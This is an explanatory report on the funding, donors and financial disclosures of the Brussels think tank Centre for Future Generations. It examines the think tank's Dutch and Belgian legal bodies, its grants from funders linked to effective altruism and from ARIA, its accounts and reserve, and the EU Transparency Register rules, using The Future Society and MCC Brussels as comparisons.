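# Centre for Future Generations: funding, donors and financial disclosure

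## What the Centre for Future Generations is and where it reports its funding

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a non-profit think tank in Brussels that works on the governance of emerging technologies. It studies technologies that it considers fast-moving and still largely ungoverned, briefs European officials on them and argues for particular policies. CFG presents itself as an independent "think-and-do tank". Whether it is independent depends partly on who funds it, so anyone who relies on its work has a reason to check its donors and accounts. Much of this information is public, but it is spread across several places, appears under more than one name and covers two legal bodies.

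The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives examples of work from each of CFG's four programmes. The advanced AI team published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a European research institute for the most capable AI systems, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The biotechnology team pressed for biosecurity safeguards in the EU's planned Biotech Act. The neurotechnology team, which works on devices that read or influence brain activity, mapped 271 companies in the field. The climate interventions team studies solar radiation modification (SRM), a group of proposed methods for cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, and who should be allowed to decide about it. An Incubator hosts shorter projects, the first on the energy demand of data centres. CFG reports 35 full-time equivalent staff for 2025. Because CFG covers such different subjects,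 it can receive funding from donors who have little in common, such as one worried about AI and another worried about the climate.

The technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived the organisation in 2021, according to *International Center for Future Generations (ICFG)*, a profile on the international development platform Devex. It began work a year later with an office in Rotterdam and opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023. It was then called the International Center for Future Generations, or ICFG. The longer name was still in use in autumn 2024, when Reddel and Pataki wrote *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* for the "International Centre for Future Generations".

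It therefore helps to search funders' grants databases for CFG's old name as well, and for both spellings of "Centre". CFG uses both spellings in its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), with "Centre" on the cover and "Center" in the entry for the statutory name. Registration numbers are more reliable. The Dutch body is registered at the Dutch Chamber of Commerce under number 82190720, and the Belgian one has company number 0801.920.576. However, CFG's *Financial information* page leaves out the last digit of the Dutch fiscal number, which the policy plan gives as 862370279.

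### Two legal bodies

The Dutch body, Stichting Centre for Future Generations (Stichting CFG), is a foundation (*stichting* in Dutch). The Belgian body, CFG vzw, is a non-profit association (abbreviated *vzw* in Dutch and ASBL in French). Stichting CFG receives the outside donations. CFG vzw, which dates from May 2023, employs staff in Brussels and carries out the work there. CFG's policy plan has only one sentence on the link between them, which states that donations from the Stichting fund the association. The two are not independent of each other, since Stichting CFG also sits on the association's board, alongside de Groot.

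The same donation can thus appear as income in both bodies' accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors give Stichting CFG €1 million in a year and it passes €800,000 to the Belgian body. The Dutch body has an income of €1 million and the Belgian body €800,000. Adding the two gives €1.8 million, although outside donors gave only €1 million.

Reading only one set of figures leads to other mistakes. The Belgian accounts list Stichting CFG as the only source of the money from the Netherlands, so they don't show which foundations fund the Stichting, or how much it spends itself or keeps in reserve. The Dutch accounts record the payment to Brussels as a donation, which a reader could mistake for a grant to an unrelated charity.

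CFG does not always distinguish clearly between the two bodies. One sentence on its *Financial information* page describes CFG, as if it were a single entity, as a public benefit organisation under Dutch law and an "international non-profit association (ASBL)" under Belgian law. Belgium has a separate legal form for international associations (AISBL), but the policy plan does not mention it and describes the Belgian body as an ordinary association. The CFG annual report gives one total for the year's spending, which appears to cover both bodies, since a little over half of it went on personnel and the Belgian association is the employer in Brussels. That makes it the better figure for the size of the whole operation, but a poor one to compare with either body's accounts without first working out what each paid for.

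### The advanced AI programme and Arq

During 2026 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also reduced its work on advanced AI, the field that draws the most questions about its donors. CFG announced in a short notice on its website, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, that its board had decided to move the current advanced AI work into a new foundation, Arq. Max Reddel, who had been at CFG since November 2022 according to its news list, leads Arq.

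The notice is undated but was online by 11 May 2026. A few days earlier, an event page for Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe* already introduced David Janků, the lead author of a CFG report on AI preparedness, as a member of Arq who had previously worked at CFG. The policy plan that the board approved on 4 November 2025 still lists advanced AI, and the CERN for AI in particular, as the first of the programmes for 2026. The decision was therefore most likely made between 4 November 2025 and early May 2026.

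CFG says it moved the work to Arq because preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of intellectual work) had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions, and a field moving that fast deserved its own institution. CFG mentions no financial motive. It describes Arq as "financially and operationally independent from CFG", which means CFG will not fund Arq. In the notice, CFG does not name any funder or say whether any grant for advanced AI moved to Arq with the work.

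Two other documents from June 2026 mention Arq. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) describes it as an AI-focused think tank but does not discuss its funding. The article is about a fictional scenario of Europe's decline, two of whose authors work at Arq. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says that Arq paid for "things like a website and professional translation" and that the scenario's authors received no funding from the AI industry. That assurance covers the scenario, not Arq's donors, whom *About* does not name, so readers have to look for them in Arq's own disclosures.

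The split does not affect the published accounts, which run to the end of 2025, because the AI programme was part of CFG for that whole period. From 2026 on, the two organisations need to be checked separately. The July 2026 annual report could mislead readers on this point, because it describes the AI programme at some length but does not mention Arq. CFG still works on AI, with more attention to how far people should delegate decisions to AI systems, so a grant for "AI governance" in 2027 could go to either organisation.

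### Kinds of support and kinds of donor

CFG divides its income into general operating support, which it may spend on anything within its mission, and programme-specific support, which is tied to one programme or project. According to its *Funding principles* page in October 2025, the Powoki Foundation provided general operating support, and seed funding from two other foundations, one of them Schuurman's, covered baseline costs for the first five years. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) provides programme-specific support for SAFEGEOGOV, a project on how governments could handle SRM in the 2030s.

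A tied grant shows that a donor wanted a particular topic studied, but it has less bearing on the rest of the organisation. General support leaves the choice of topics to CFG, but if one donor supplies a large part of it, the whole organisation, including programmes that don't interest that donor, depends on the donor's goodwill. General support therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as tied grants, even though it comes with fewer conditions.

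CFG's short descriptions of its funding need checking against its lists. On a summary page, CFG calls its funding "entirely philanthropic", despite the grant from ARIA, a public agency. *Funding principles* states more exactly that CFG accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations but is open to grants from research agencies and public institutions. CFG gives no threshold for what counts as "primary".

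Some of CFG's money comes through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays into the account and later recommends where the money should go, but the charity owns the money and makes the grant. The charity may therefore be the only name the public sees. CFG's list from October 2025 includes funding from DAFgiving360, a US charity that runs such accounts, "made possible by the generosity of The LAD Climate Fund". Many recipients disclose only the charity's name, but CFG does not say which person or family funds The LAD Climate Fund.

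Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per unit of money. Part of it concluded early on that advanced AI could be among the gravest risks to humanity, and donors close to it became a large source of funding for AI safety. The best known is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, on the movement's online forum, profiles others, including SFF, which is funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn and directs most of its grants to reducing extreme risks from AI, and a Swiss non-profit previously called Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures.

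It is natural to ask whether a think tank with an advanced AI programme has links to effective altruist funders. Funders are seldom labelled this way, because "effective altruist" is not a legal category, public registers don't record it, and some funders share the movement's priorities without accepting the name. A careful checker first identifies which funder gave the money, then uses that funder's own statements to judge how close it is to the movement.

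### Four places to look

CFG names its donors on its website's funding page. It does so voluntarily, having committed in its policy plan to publish a list of its funders on its website and in its annual report. The October 2025 version of the page listed seed funders, general funders and seven entries under programme-specific support. It gave no amounts or dates and did not show which programme each supporter funded.

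The page has since become harder to search. As of August 2026, CFG's *Funding principles* still includes the sentence introducing the programme supporters, but their names no longer follow in the text and now seem to appear only as logos. A text search will miss a donor shown only as a logo, so readers have to check the page by eye and compare it with archived copies. The list can also be out of date. In its news list, CFG mentions a grant from Giving Green for its work on climate interventions, but Giving Green was not on the October 2025 list.

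CFG's annual report presents its finances alongside its activities. The 2025 edition, published in July 2026, gives total spending, a breakdown by type of cost, the year's income, and the amount CFG drew from its continuity reserve, which is money set aside to keep it working when income falls short. CFG counts annual reports among the documents it publishes to meet Dutch requirements, but it chooses the layout and highlights itself. The report thanks supporters on a page of logos but does not state how much each one gave.

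The report's chapter on finances ends with a link to the third document, the ANBI form, under the heading "CFG's Annual Financial Report". ANBI is the Dutch status for public benefit organisations. It makes gifts tax-deductible for donors and exempts the foundation from tax on the gifts it receives. In return, the Dutch tax authority requires the organisation to publish certain information. The form is Stichting CFG's standard yearly disclosure, with a balance sheet and a statement of income and spending. CFG has less freedom over presentation in this form than in the other three documents, so it is the best basis for comparing years.

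CFG's policy plan lists what it publishes as an ANBI: registration details, objectives, the policy plan itself, board members, pay policy, contact details, and financial statements with annual reports. It does not include a list of donors. CFG also commits in the plan to updating the information within six months of the end of the financial year, so the figures for 2026 should be out by the middle of 2027.

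The last of the four documents, the EU Transparency Register, serves as a cross-check. It is a public database, run by the EU institutions, in which organisations that seek to influence EU policy declare their activities and finances. The institutions require registration for some forms of access, such as meetings with European Commissioners and their cabinets. CFG has had such meetings, including one in 2025 with the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis on the Biotech Act. An entry can show a contributor's name next to an amount, which the other three documents do not. However, the organisation fills in the entry itself and has to name only its larger contributors.

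CFG's entry number is 286697151251-49. The *Financial information* page lists this number under the name of the Dutch foundation, while the annual report lists it below the details of the Belgian association. Anyone comparing the declared budget with another figure first needs to check in the entry which of the two bodies it covers.

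## Identifying the donors, including those linked to effective altruism

The fullest public list of donors to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is from October 2025, when CFG named ten on its funding page. Two provided the seed money, one gives general operating support and seven support particular programmes. The amounts are available only from the donors' own records, and only some donors publish them. Giving Green, which researches climate charities and runs a grant fund, has also reported making grants to CFG, although it was not among the ten.

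### The seed funders and the Powoki Foundation

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) received its seed money from the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation. CFG describes Dreamery's gift as part of the philanthropy of Steven Schuurman, CFG's co-founder and chair. It also discloses that Dreamery has backed youth-led campaign groups and pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level. None of these disclosures connects Dreamery with effective altruism.

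The seed money covers five years of baseline costs, but CFG does not say when that period began. It ends in 2026 if it began with CFG's founding in 2021, or in 2027 if it began when CFG started work in 2022. CFG will then need other funding for those costs or renewed support from the same two donors.

CFG discloses much less about Tanka and its own general funder, the Powoki Foundation. It names no person behind either foundation and gives no country or registration number for them. Web searches do not reveal whose money they distribute.

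The information may still be public. If either foundation is Dutch, the Chamber of Commerce register should list its directors, and if it has ANBI status, it must publish the names of its board members. Directors are not always the people who supplied the money, so these names might not identify the donors. Until someone checks, the people behind both foundations are best recorded as unknown. This gap matters because neither foundation's money is tied to a single programme.

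### The seven programme supporters

The table sorts the programme supporters on the October 2025 list by their link to effective altruism. "Direct" means the organisation belongs to the movement or is closely associated with it. "Unclear" means the organisation passes on other people's money and CFG does not name the original donor.

| Programme supporter | What it is | Link to effective altruism |
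|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants, in partnership with Manifund | A blogger's grant programme, working with an online funding platform | Direct |
| Giving What We Can USA | US arm of an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities | Direct, but the original donor is unnamed |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A fund for AI safety work | Unclear, though its field makes a link likely |
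| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | A Californian charity that hosts donor-advised funds | Unclear |
| The LAD Climate Fund, through DAFgiving360 | A private climate fund that gives through a donor-advised fund | None known |
| The Long Term for Planet and People foundation | A foundation that CFG does not describe further | None known |
| ARIA | A British public agency that funds research | None known |

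ACX Grants has the clearest link to effective altruism, because the blogger who runs it, Scott Alexander, has publicly defended the movement for years. Giving What We Can has been part of the movement from the start and is best known for asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. It also collects donations and passes them on, so the money CFG received from it may have come from a fund or person that CFG does not name.

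The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is harder to link to effective altruism. Its focus on AI safety makes a link likely, but people outside the movement also give to AI safety. CFG does not say whose money the fund distributes. It adds the word "Transatlantic" in brackets after the fund's name without explanation.

CFG discloses even less about its money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, naming neither the donor nor the programme it supports. The foundation holds accounts for many donors with very different interests. CFG was more open about its DAFgiving360 funding, which it credited to The LAD Climate Fund. Larry Birenbaum, formerly of the technology company Cisco, is among the people behind that fund, which pays for SRM work at many other organisations.

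The name of the Long Term for Planet and People foundation does not by itself show a connection to effective altruism. Readers who know the field might infer one because longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, is closely associated with effective altruism. But environmental funders also use "long term" as an ordinary phrase.

The list may have changed since October 2025. The Centre for Future Generations gives only the Long Term foundation's name as readable text on the supporters page of its July 2026 annual report, so readers have to identify the others from their logos.

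### Open Philanthropy

There is no known grant to CFG from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, although it has funded AI governance, research on SRM and a comparable think tank, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The institute is based in Geneva and works on international cooperation over the most advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $1,461,194 in general support for the institute over two years.

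No such entry has been found. CFG's October 2025 list does not include Open Philanthropy, but it does include a $30,000 grant from ACX Grants, so CFG was not leaving out small donors. Web searches for CFG's current and former names found neither an Open Philanthropy grant nor a news report of one. A grant's small size would not explain its absence either, since Open Philanthropy publishes some very small ones, such as $13,140 for a Mexican university to study the effects of lead exposure.

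A firmer answer than these checks give would require searching the funder's complete grants database and the Good Ventures database for "Future Generations", the part common to all of CFG's names. An empty result would still not rule out a grant that the funder has not published or one made too recently to appear.

In an application on the funding website Manifund, the Centre for Future Generations wrote that it had developed its AI scenarios with input from experts at several organisations, including Open Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch AI and RAND Corporation. This is the only documented contact between the Centre and Open Philanthropy, and it did not involve money. Think tanks routinely ask outside experts to comment on their drafts.

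The donor behind the Silicon Valley Community Foundation entry is unnamed and could be almost anyone with an account there. The entry is a good reason to ask CFG who the donor was, but it is no evidence of a hidden grant from Open Philanthropy.

### The ACX grant, euro by euro

The ACX grant is small, but CFG has documented it better than any other. ACX Grants awarded $30,000 in its 2025 round, and CFG received €25,613 after currency conversion and transfer fees. On 30 July 2026 the Centre for Future Generations posted a final report on Manifund with a full account of the spending:

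| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary of a foresight analyst, January to April 2026 | €25,034.62 |
| Subscription to AI research tools | €326.70 |
| Local transport and rail travel | €217.92 |
| Software and cloud services | €31.15 |
| A working lunch with policymakers | €21.00 |
| **Total** | **€25,631.39** |

About 98% of the money went on one person's salary, and the grant covered 85% of what that person cost CFG over the four months. CFG overspent by €18.39 and paid the difference from its core funds.

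The analyst worked on *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios that range from slower progress to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. CFG had sought the grant for basic modelling tools and a dashboard to compare the scenarios with real-world indicators such as unemployment. In its final report, CFG describes work on both but names an April 2026 report on AI preparedness as the main output. For the preparedness report, the team tested more than forty policy options against the five scenarios and published the twenty that held up in all of them. CFG also presented the scenarios to officials from the European Commission and national governments.

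A donor linked to effective altruism paid for AI policy work that CFG presented directly to EU officials. The grant equalled about a third of one percent of the €7.28 million that CFG spent in 2025. It funded updating and applying scenarios that CFG had already published, so it can't explain why CFG took up the subject. The grant period ended just before the AI programme moved to Arq.

CFG's chief executive, Thomas Lingard, posted the report on behalf of Stichting CFG, so the Dutch body was the formal recipient, even if the analyst was on the Brussels payroll.

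### Giving Green's two grants

Giving Green granted CFG $100,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and $150,000 in the last quarter of 2025, both for work on SRM governance. The amounts come from the table of past grants on the Giving Green Fund's website, which lists CFG as "Center for Future Generations" in both years. Giving Green also published a description of each grant's purpose, without the amount. It wrote in both descriptions that it "plans to award" the money, so only the table confirms that it made the grants.

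The first grant went to a study of how countries might come to use SRM and what rules they would then need. Giving Green's *International Center for Future Generations* (2024) lists the Australian National University and an unnamed "major international organization" as partners. The subject and the partners closely match SAFEGEOGOV, which CFG began in June 2025 with the same university, the OECD and the University of Leeds. Giving Green probably paid for an early stage of the work that ARIA then funded on a larger scale.

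The second grant is less restricted. Giving Green's *Centre for Future Generations* (2025) describes it as general operational support for the Climate Interventions programme, which CFG still classes as programme-specific support. CFG planned to strengthen the team, pay for partnerships with influential organisations and hold a global conference in Brussels in 2026 on how to govern SRM research. It also hoped to help find SRM an agreed institutional home within the United Nations system.

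Giving Green is directly linked to effective altruism, mainly because it looks for the climate projects that achieve the most per dollar, which is the movement's general method applied to one cause. It also posts news of its fund on the movement's online forum, though this is weaker evidence because outsiders can post there too.

Giving Green may be missing from CFG's October 2025 donor list because Giving What We Can USA, which is on the list, handled its payment. CFG would then have named the organisation that sent the money instead of the one that chose the recipient. The timing fits, since the first grant came almost a year before the list. The explanation is unconfirmed, because Giving Green does not say which legal entity pays its grants and CFG does not say what it received from Giving What We Can USA. If it is wrong, CFG left a $100,000 grant off its list, and Giving What We Can USA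 is a separate donor linked to effective altruism whose contribution is unknown.

The grants also led to a public endorsement from Effectief Geven, a Belgian giving adviser. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG among the first Belgian nonprofits recognised by Effectief Geven*, the adviser named CFG one of its promising Belgian nonprofits, and Lingard accepted the certificate on 2 September 2026. Effectief Geven advises people on how to do the most good per euro, and it bases its climate recommendations on research by the evaluators Giving Green and Founders Pledge. To qualify as a promising nonprofit, an organisation must recently have received a substantial grant from one of the evaluators Effectief Geven relies on.

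The listing follows from Giving Green's decision to fund CFG, so it is not an independent assessment. The only other organisation listed, the Institute for European Environmental Policy, also appears in Giving Green's table of grants. CFG does not mention receiving money from Effectief Geven itself, but the listing may bring in donations from people who follow Effectief Geven's advice.

The ACX and Giving Green grants, awarded between late 2024 and the end of 2025, total $280,000. This is the full documented amount from donors directly linked to effective altruism, and it is small compared with CFG's income of €5.58 million in 2025 alone. The true total could be higher, because the amount from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is unknown and the Giving What We Can USA entry may be a separate grant.

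### ARIA and the SAFEGEOGOV project

ARIA's award for SAFEGEOGOV is the largest grant to CFG with a published amount, but only about a third of it is for CFG's own work. In ARIA's *SAFEGEOGOV* (2025), a grant letter dated 30 May 2025, the agency offered Stichting CFG up to £1,255,090 for a project running from 1 June 2025 to 1 November 2026. The Dutch body is the sole recipient and is responsible for managing the money among the partners. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, the web page of the £56.8 million programme to which the project belongs, gives the approximate split:

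| Partner | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| University of Leeds | £460,000 |
| Centre for Future Generations | £420,000 |
| OECD | £220,000 |
| Australian National University | £150,000 |

Leeds has the largest share of the funding, although CFG leads the project. The University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies* values the university's part at £462,000, which agrees with ARIA's figure, and names CFG as a partner. ARIA's contract with CFG is for £1.25 million, but CFG's own share is only about a third of that.

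The £1,255,090 is also a maximum. ARIA pays only for eligible costs that CFG can document, and it reviews the project every quarter, after which it can raise, cut or end the funding. For grants over £500,000, it also requires an independent auditor or accountant to confirm each year that the recipient spent the money on the project. No other donor has published terms this detailed for its support of CFG.

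Under the grant's terms, CFG needs ARIA's written agreement to change the project's activities, and it may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests. It may not take money from anyone else for the same activities, so Giving Green's grants should have paid for different work, even where the subjects overlap. CFG may not spend the grant on lobbying, which ARIA defines as trying to influence government, political activity, legislation or regulation.

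The line between lobbying, which the grant cannot fund, and permitted work is fine, because the project includes briefings for policymakers and aims to put SRM governance on the political agenda. The partners planned to present their work to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a meeting of senior officials, in October 2026. Under ARIA's terms, CFG can use the grant to explain the scenarios and governance options to those officials, but it would need other money to press them for a particular law.

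## Reading the accounts and the EU Transparency Register entry

Stichting CFG, the Dutch body, spent more than it took in during both 2024 and 2025, and had little of its reserve left by the end of 2025. Its yearly forms show enough to work this out, but they don't name donors. The EU Transparency Register can provide the names of the largest donors, but its rules let an organisation of CFG's size leave out most of the others.

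### Rebuilding the budget

The first document to open is the Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement*, its ANBI form for 2025. The balance sheet is on the fourth page and the statement of income and expenditure is on the last two, both with figures for 2024 alongside. The 2024 form also gives figures for 2023. Income and spending for 2024 are the same in both forms, so the figures for 2023 to 2025 make one series. The last column of the table comes from the annual report.

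| | 2023, form | 2024, form | 2025, form | 2025, annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,660,000 | €3,730,060 | €5,416,507 | about €5,580,000 |
| Spending | €1,962,502 | €4,796,626 | €7,121,698 | €7,282,136 |
| Result | +€697,498 | −€1,066,566 | −€1,705,191 | about −€1,702,000 |

Income doubled in two years, but spending grew to more than 3.5 times its 2023 level. Over the three years, Stichting CFG spent about €2.07 million more than it received.

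The annual report's 2025 figures for income and spending are each about €160,000 higher than those in the form, so the deficit is almost the same in both. CFG does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the annual report covers both legal bodies, and that the Belgian association, CFG vzw, received and spent about €160,000 that did not come from the Stichting.

Staff costs support this reading. In its annual report, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) puts its 2025 staff costs at €3.9 million, covering salaries, contractors and people employed through outside firms. The form lists personnel costs of €1,973,780 for the Stichting. Another body, probably the association, must have paid the remaining €1.9 million or so. CFG must also have left the Stichting's payments to the association out of the combined total, because adding the two bodies' spending would give nearly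 €12 million.

### How the form classes the money

All income for the three years appears to be on one line, "grants from other not-for-profit organisations". The label describes the body that made the payment, so money that a wealthy individual gives through a foundation counts as a grant from a non-profit.

The line for government grants is empty, even for 2025, but this is not evidence that CFG takes no public money. The project that ARIA funds through Stichting CFG began in June 2025. CFG may have recorded ARIA's money on the line for non-profits, or it may not have counted any of it as the Stichting's income in 2025.

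The spending side has four lines with figures on them:

| Spending by Stichting CFG | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | €841,558 | €3,250,405 | €4,769,341 |
| Lobbying and advocacy | €417,386 | €610,720 | €939,563 |
| Management and administration | €626,080 | €916,079 | €1,409,345 |
| "Recruitment expenses" | €77,478 | €19,422 | €3,449 |

"Gifts" made up two thirds of spending in 2025. CFG does not name the recipients in the form, but most of the money probably went to CFG vzw. The Stichting may also have passed some of the money on to its partners in the ARIA project.

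The €939,563 for "lobbying and advocacy" is 13% of the 2025 total, but it is a poor measure of how much CFG spends on influencing policy. CFG left the form's separate line for research empty, although research is much of what a think tank does. In the 2024 form, CFG noted that it was founded mainly for "research and advocacy" and that most of its personnel costs serve those purposes. The lobbying line therefore probably includes research by the Stichting's own staff. Lobbying by the staff in Brussels would be counted under "gifts" instead, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

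"Recruitment expenses" is almost certainly a literal translation of *wervingskosten*, the Dutch term for fundraising costs, and doesn't refer to hiring. The amount fell to €3,449 in a year when CFG was looking for new donors, so the pay of whoever did the fundraising is probably recorded on another line.

### Reading the balance sheet

The balance sheet gives a less comfortable picture than the statement of income and spending.

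| Stichting CFG | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | €5,074,700 | €964,175 | −€4,110,525 |
| Money owed to it, and accrued income | €48,724 | €501,256 | +€452,532 |
| Tangible assets, such as equipment | €43,665 | €28,808 | −€14,857 |
| **Total assets** | **€5,167,089** | **€1,494,239** | **−€3,672,850** |
| Current liabilities (short-term debts) | €2,351,142 | €1,029,263 | −€1,321,879 |
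| Continuity reserve | €2,815,947 | €464,976 | −€2,350,971 |

Cash fell by €4.11 million, far more than the deficit of €1.71 million. Two ordinary changes explain part of the difference. Stichting CFG reduced its short-term debts by €1.32 million, and other parties owed it about €450,000 more at the end of the year than at the start. The form does not show what the debts were. They may have included grants that donors had paid in advance for later work, in which case much of the €5.07 million was never free to spend.

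That leaves about €646,000, and the reserve is lower than expected by the same amount. Subtracting the deficit of €1,705,191 from the reserve of €2,815,947 gives €1,110,756, but CFG reports €464,976. CFG might have charged a correction for an earlier year directly to the reserve, or moved money from the reserve to another heading because a donor had intended it for later. It could also be a mistake. A revised result for 2024 can't be the cause, since that year's figures are the same in both forms.

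Full annual accounts normally include a note on how the reserve changed during the year. The form has a space for a link to such accounts, but CFG left it blank. The box for explaining the balance sheet only repeats the size of the reserve. Anyone who wants to know how the reserve changed will have to ask CFG for the full accounts.

In its annual report, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls the 2025 shortfall "a planned use of our continuity reserve to grow activity ahead of confirmed income" and says earlier core funding had built up the reserve. The figures fit that description fairly well. The reserve stood at about €3.2 million at the start of 2023, assuming only the yearly results changed it in 2023 and 2024. CFG then ran two deficits in a row while it expanded. But the explanation covers only the €1.7 million deficit, not the further €646,000.

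CFG also can't repeat the plan. At the end of 2024, the reserve would have paid for about seven months of spending at that year's rate. At the end of 2025, it would have paid for 24 days at that year's rate, and the Stichting's cash was slightly less than its short-term debts. CFG vzw may hold money of its own, which only the Belgian accounts would show. If it doesn't, CFG had to raise more or spend less in 2026. CFG describes a move away from "reliance on reserves" towards more varied income, and says it wants to stabilise at its present size.

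### What the register requires

Attempts to open CFG's entry in the EU Transparency Register failed, so this report lacks its registration date, category, declared budget, named contributors, lobbying staff and list of meetings. Other evidence narrows down only the registration date. CFG should have been registered by the time it met a Commissioner's cabinet in 2025, because that meeting required registration.

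The rules come from an agreement that the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission concluded in 2021. Companies and trade associations estimate what they spend on lobbying, and consultancies declare what each client pays them. Organisations that do not represent commercial interests, which should include CFG, report on their whole finances instead. According to the text of the agreement on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they must give:

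- their total budget for the most recent closed financial year
- their main sources of funding by category, such as grants, donations or public financing
- the name of each contributor who gave more than 10% of the total budget, and the amount, if it was above €10,000

All registrants also declare any EU grants towards their operating costs, and estimate how much staff time goes into influencing the institutions.

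*Lobbyists*, Integrity Watch EU's database built on the register, warns that comparing budgets between categories is misleading, because a non-commercial organisation declares its entire budget and only a fraction of that goes on EU lobbying. If CFG declared €7.28 million and a company declared €1 million, CFG would look like a much bigger lobbyist even if it spent less on lobbying. The staff estimates are a better basis for comparison.

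Under the 10% rule, even donors who give CFG several hundred thousand euros can go unnamed. The €10,000 minimum has no effect on an organisation with a budget above €100,000, because 10% of that budget is already more than €10,000. If CFG's 2025 budget means its income of €5.58 million, it has to name only donors who gave more than about €558,000. If it means the €7.28 million that CFG spent, the threshold is about €728,000.

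Whether ARIA appears could depend on this choice. If its award is spread evenly over 17 months, the share for 2025 is about £517,000 (roughly €600,000), which is above the first threshold but below the second. The documented grants from funders linked to effective altruism are far below both.

The disclosure threshold also rises as income grows. Measured against the Stichting's income, it was €266,000 in 2023 and about €373,000 in 2024. If a donor gave €300,000 in both years, CFG would have had to name them for 2023 but not for 2024. When a name disappears from one year's entry to the next, it is worth working out the threshold before concluding that the donor has left.

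### A fuller entry: The Future Society

The Future Society, a US non-profit that works on AI governance and also lobbies in Brussels, shows how much an entry can contain. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the entry as it stood on 23 September 2024, gives a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and five contributors:

| Contributor to The Future Society | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
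| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The five amounts equal 96% of the budget, so they show where nearly all the money came from. The Future Society disclosed slightly more than the rules require by listing the McGovern Foundation's €155,000, which was below the 10% threshold of about €199,000. It also reported that unnamed sponsors of its annual conference together provided 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue.

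The entry lists four people who spend part of their time on EU lobbying, equivalent to two full-time staff. LobbyFacts counts seven high-level meetings with the Commission, but two have the same date, subject and official and are probably one meeting listed twice. Most of the others were about the EU's AI Act.

Even this entry does not always identify the original donor. The names Silicon Valley Community Foundation and DALHAP Investments do not show whose money it was. CFG's own list of supporters has the same limitation and, unlike The Future Society's entry, does not give an amount for each name.

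### How the rules are enforced

A small secretariat with staff from the three institutions checks some of the entries. In 2024 it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing registrations, according to *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials who help run the register. By mid-November 2025 it had made more than 6,000 checks on new applications that year, but only about 1,800 on existing registrants. The register has more than 17,000 entries, so an established organisation could easily go a year or more without a check.

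Anyone with supporting evidence can complain about an entry within a year of the alleged breach. The organisation then has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about incomplete or inaccurate information and the organisation corrects it in that time, the secretariat closes the case. An organisation therefore risks little by leaving a donor out until somebody complains. In serious cases, the secretariat can remove an organisation and bar it from registering again for up to two years.

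The best-known recent case is MCC Brussels, a conservative think tank funded by the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Hungarian foundation with close ties to the former prime minister Viktor Orbán. In *CEO submits official complaint against Orban thinktank's lobbying secrecy* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that MCC Brussels had not disclosed its budget or funders. MCC Brussels had ticked a box for new organisations that had not yet closed a financial year. The group pointed out that MCC Brussels had been active since November 2022 and that its first financial year had ended in December 2023.

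MCC Brussels replies that it was still within the 24 months for which the register's guidelines allow that status, and that the secretariat accepted this in a letter of June 2025. Around the same time, MCC Brussels filed a 2024 budget of €6,367,461, all of it from the Hungarian foundation. The complaint led to no finding of hidden funding, according to MCC Brussels, but the figures became public after it was made.

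The secretariat suspended MCC Brussels on 12 June 2026, sixteen months after the complaint. Reports differ on the reason. The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions* presents the suspension as a result of the complaint about undisclosed funding, though it also mentions a dispute over how the think tank had registered. Brussels Signal's *Brussels suspends most prominent conservative think tank from transparency register* (2026), which is sympathetic to MCC Brussels, attributes the suspension to the registration dispute alone. Brussels Signal's account is more convincing because MCC Brussels had filed its financial data a year earlier.

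The dispute is about the "single registration principle", a guideline that an organisation active in several countries should register once and cover its related bodies in the same entry. The secretariat wanted one entry for MCC Brussels and its Hungarian funder. MCC Brussels argues that it is legally and editorially independent, and that the secretariat has not acted against other networks, including the conservation group WWF, which has twelve separate entries. It said it would appeal, and later published a letter from Members of the European Parliament who objected to the suspension.

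A suspended organisation loses its access passes to the Parliament and cannot meet senior officials. It can still meet individual members of the Parliament, because the rules advise but do not require them to meet only registered organisations.

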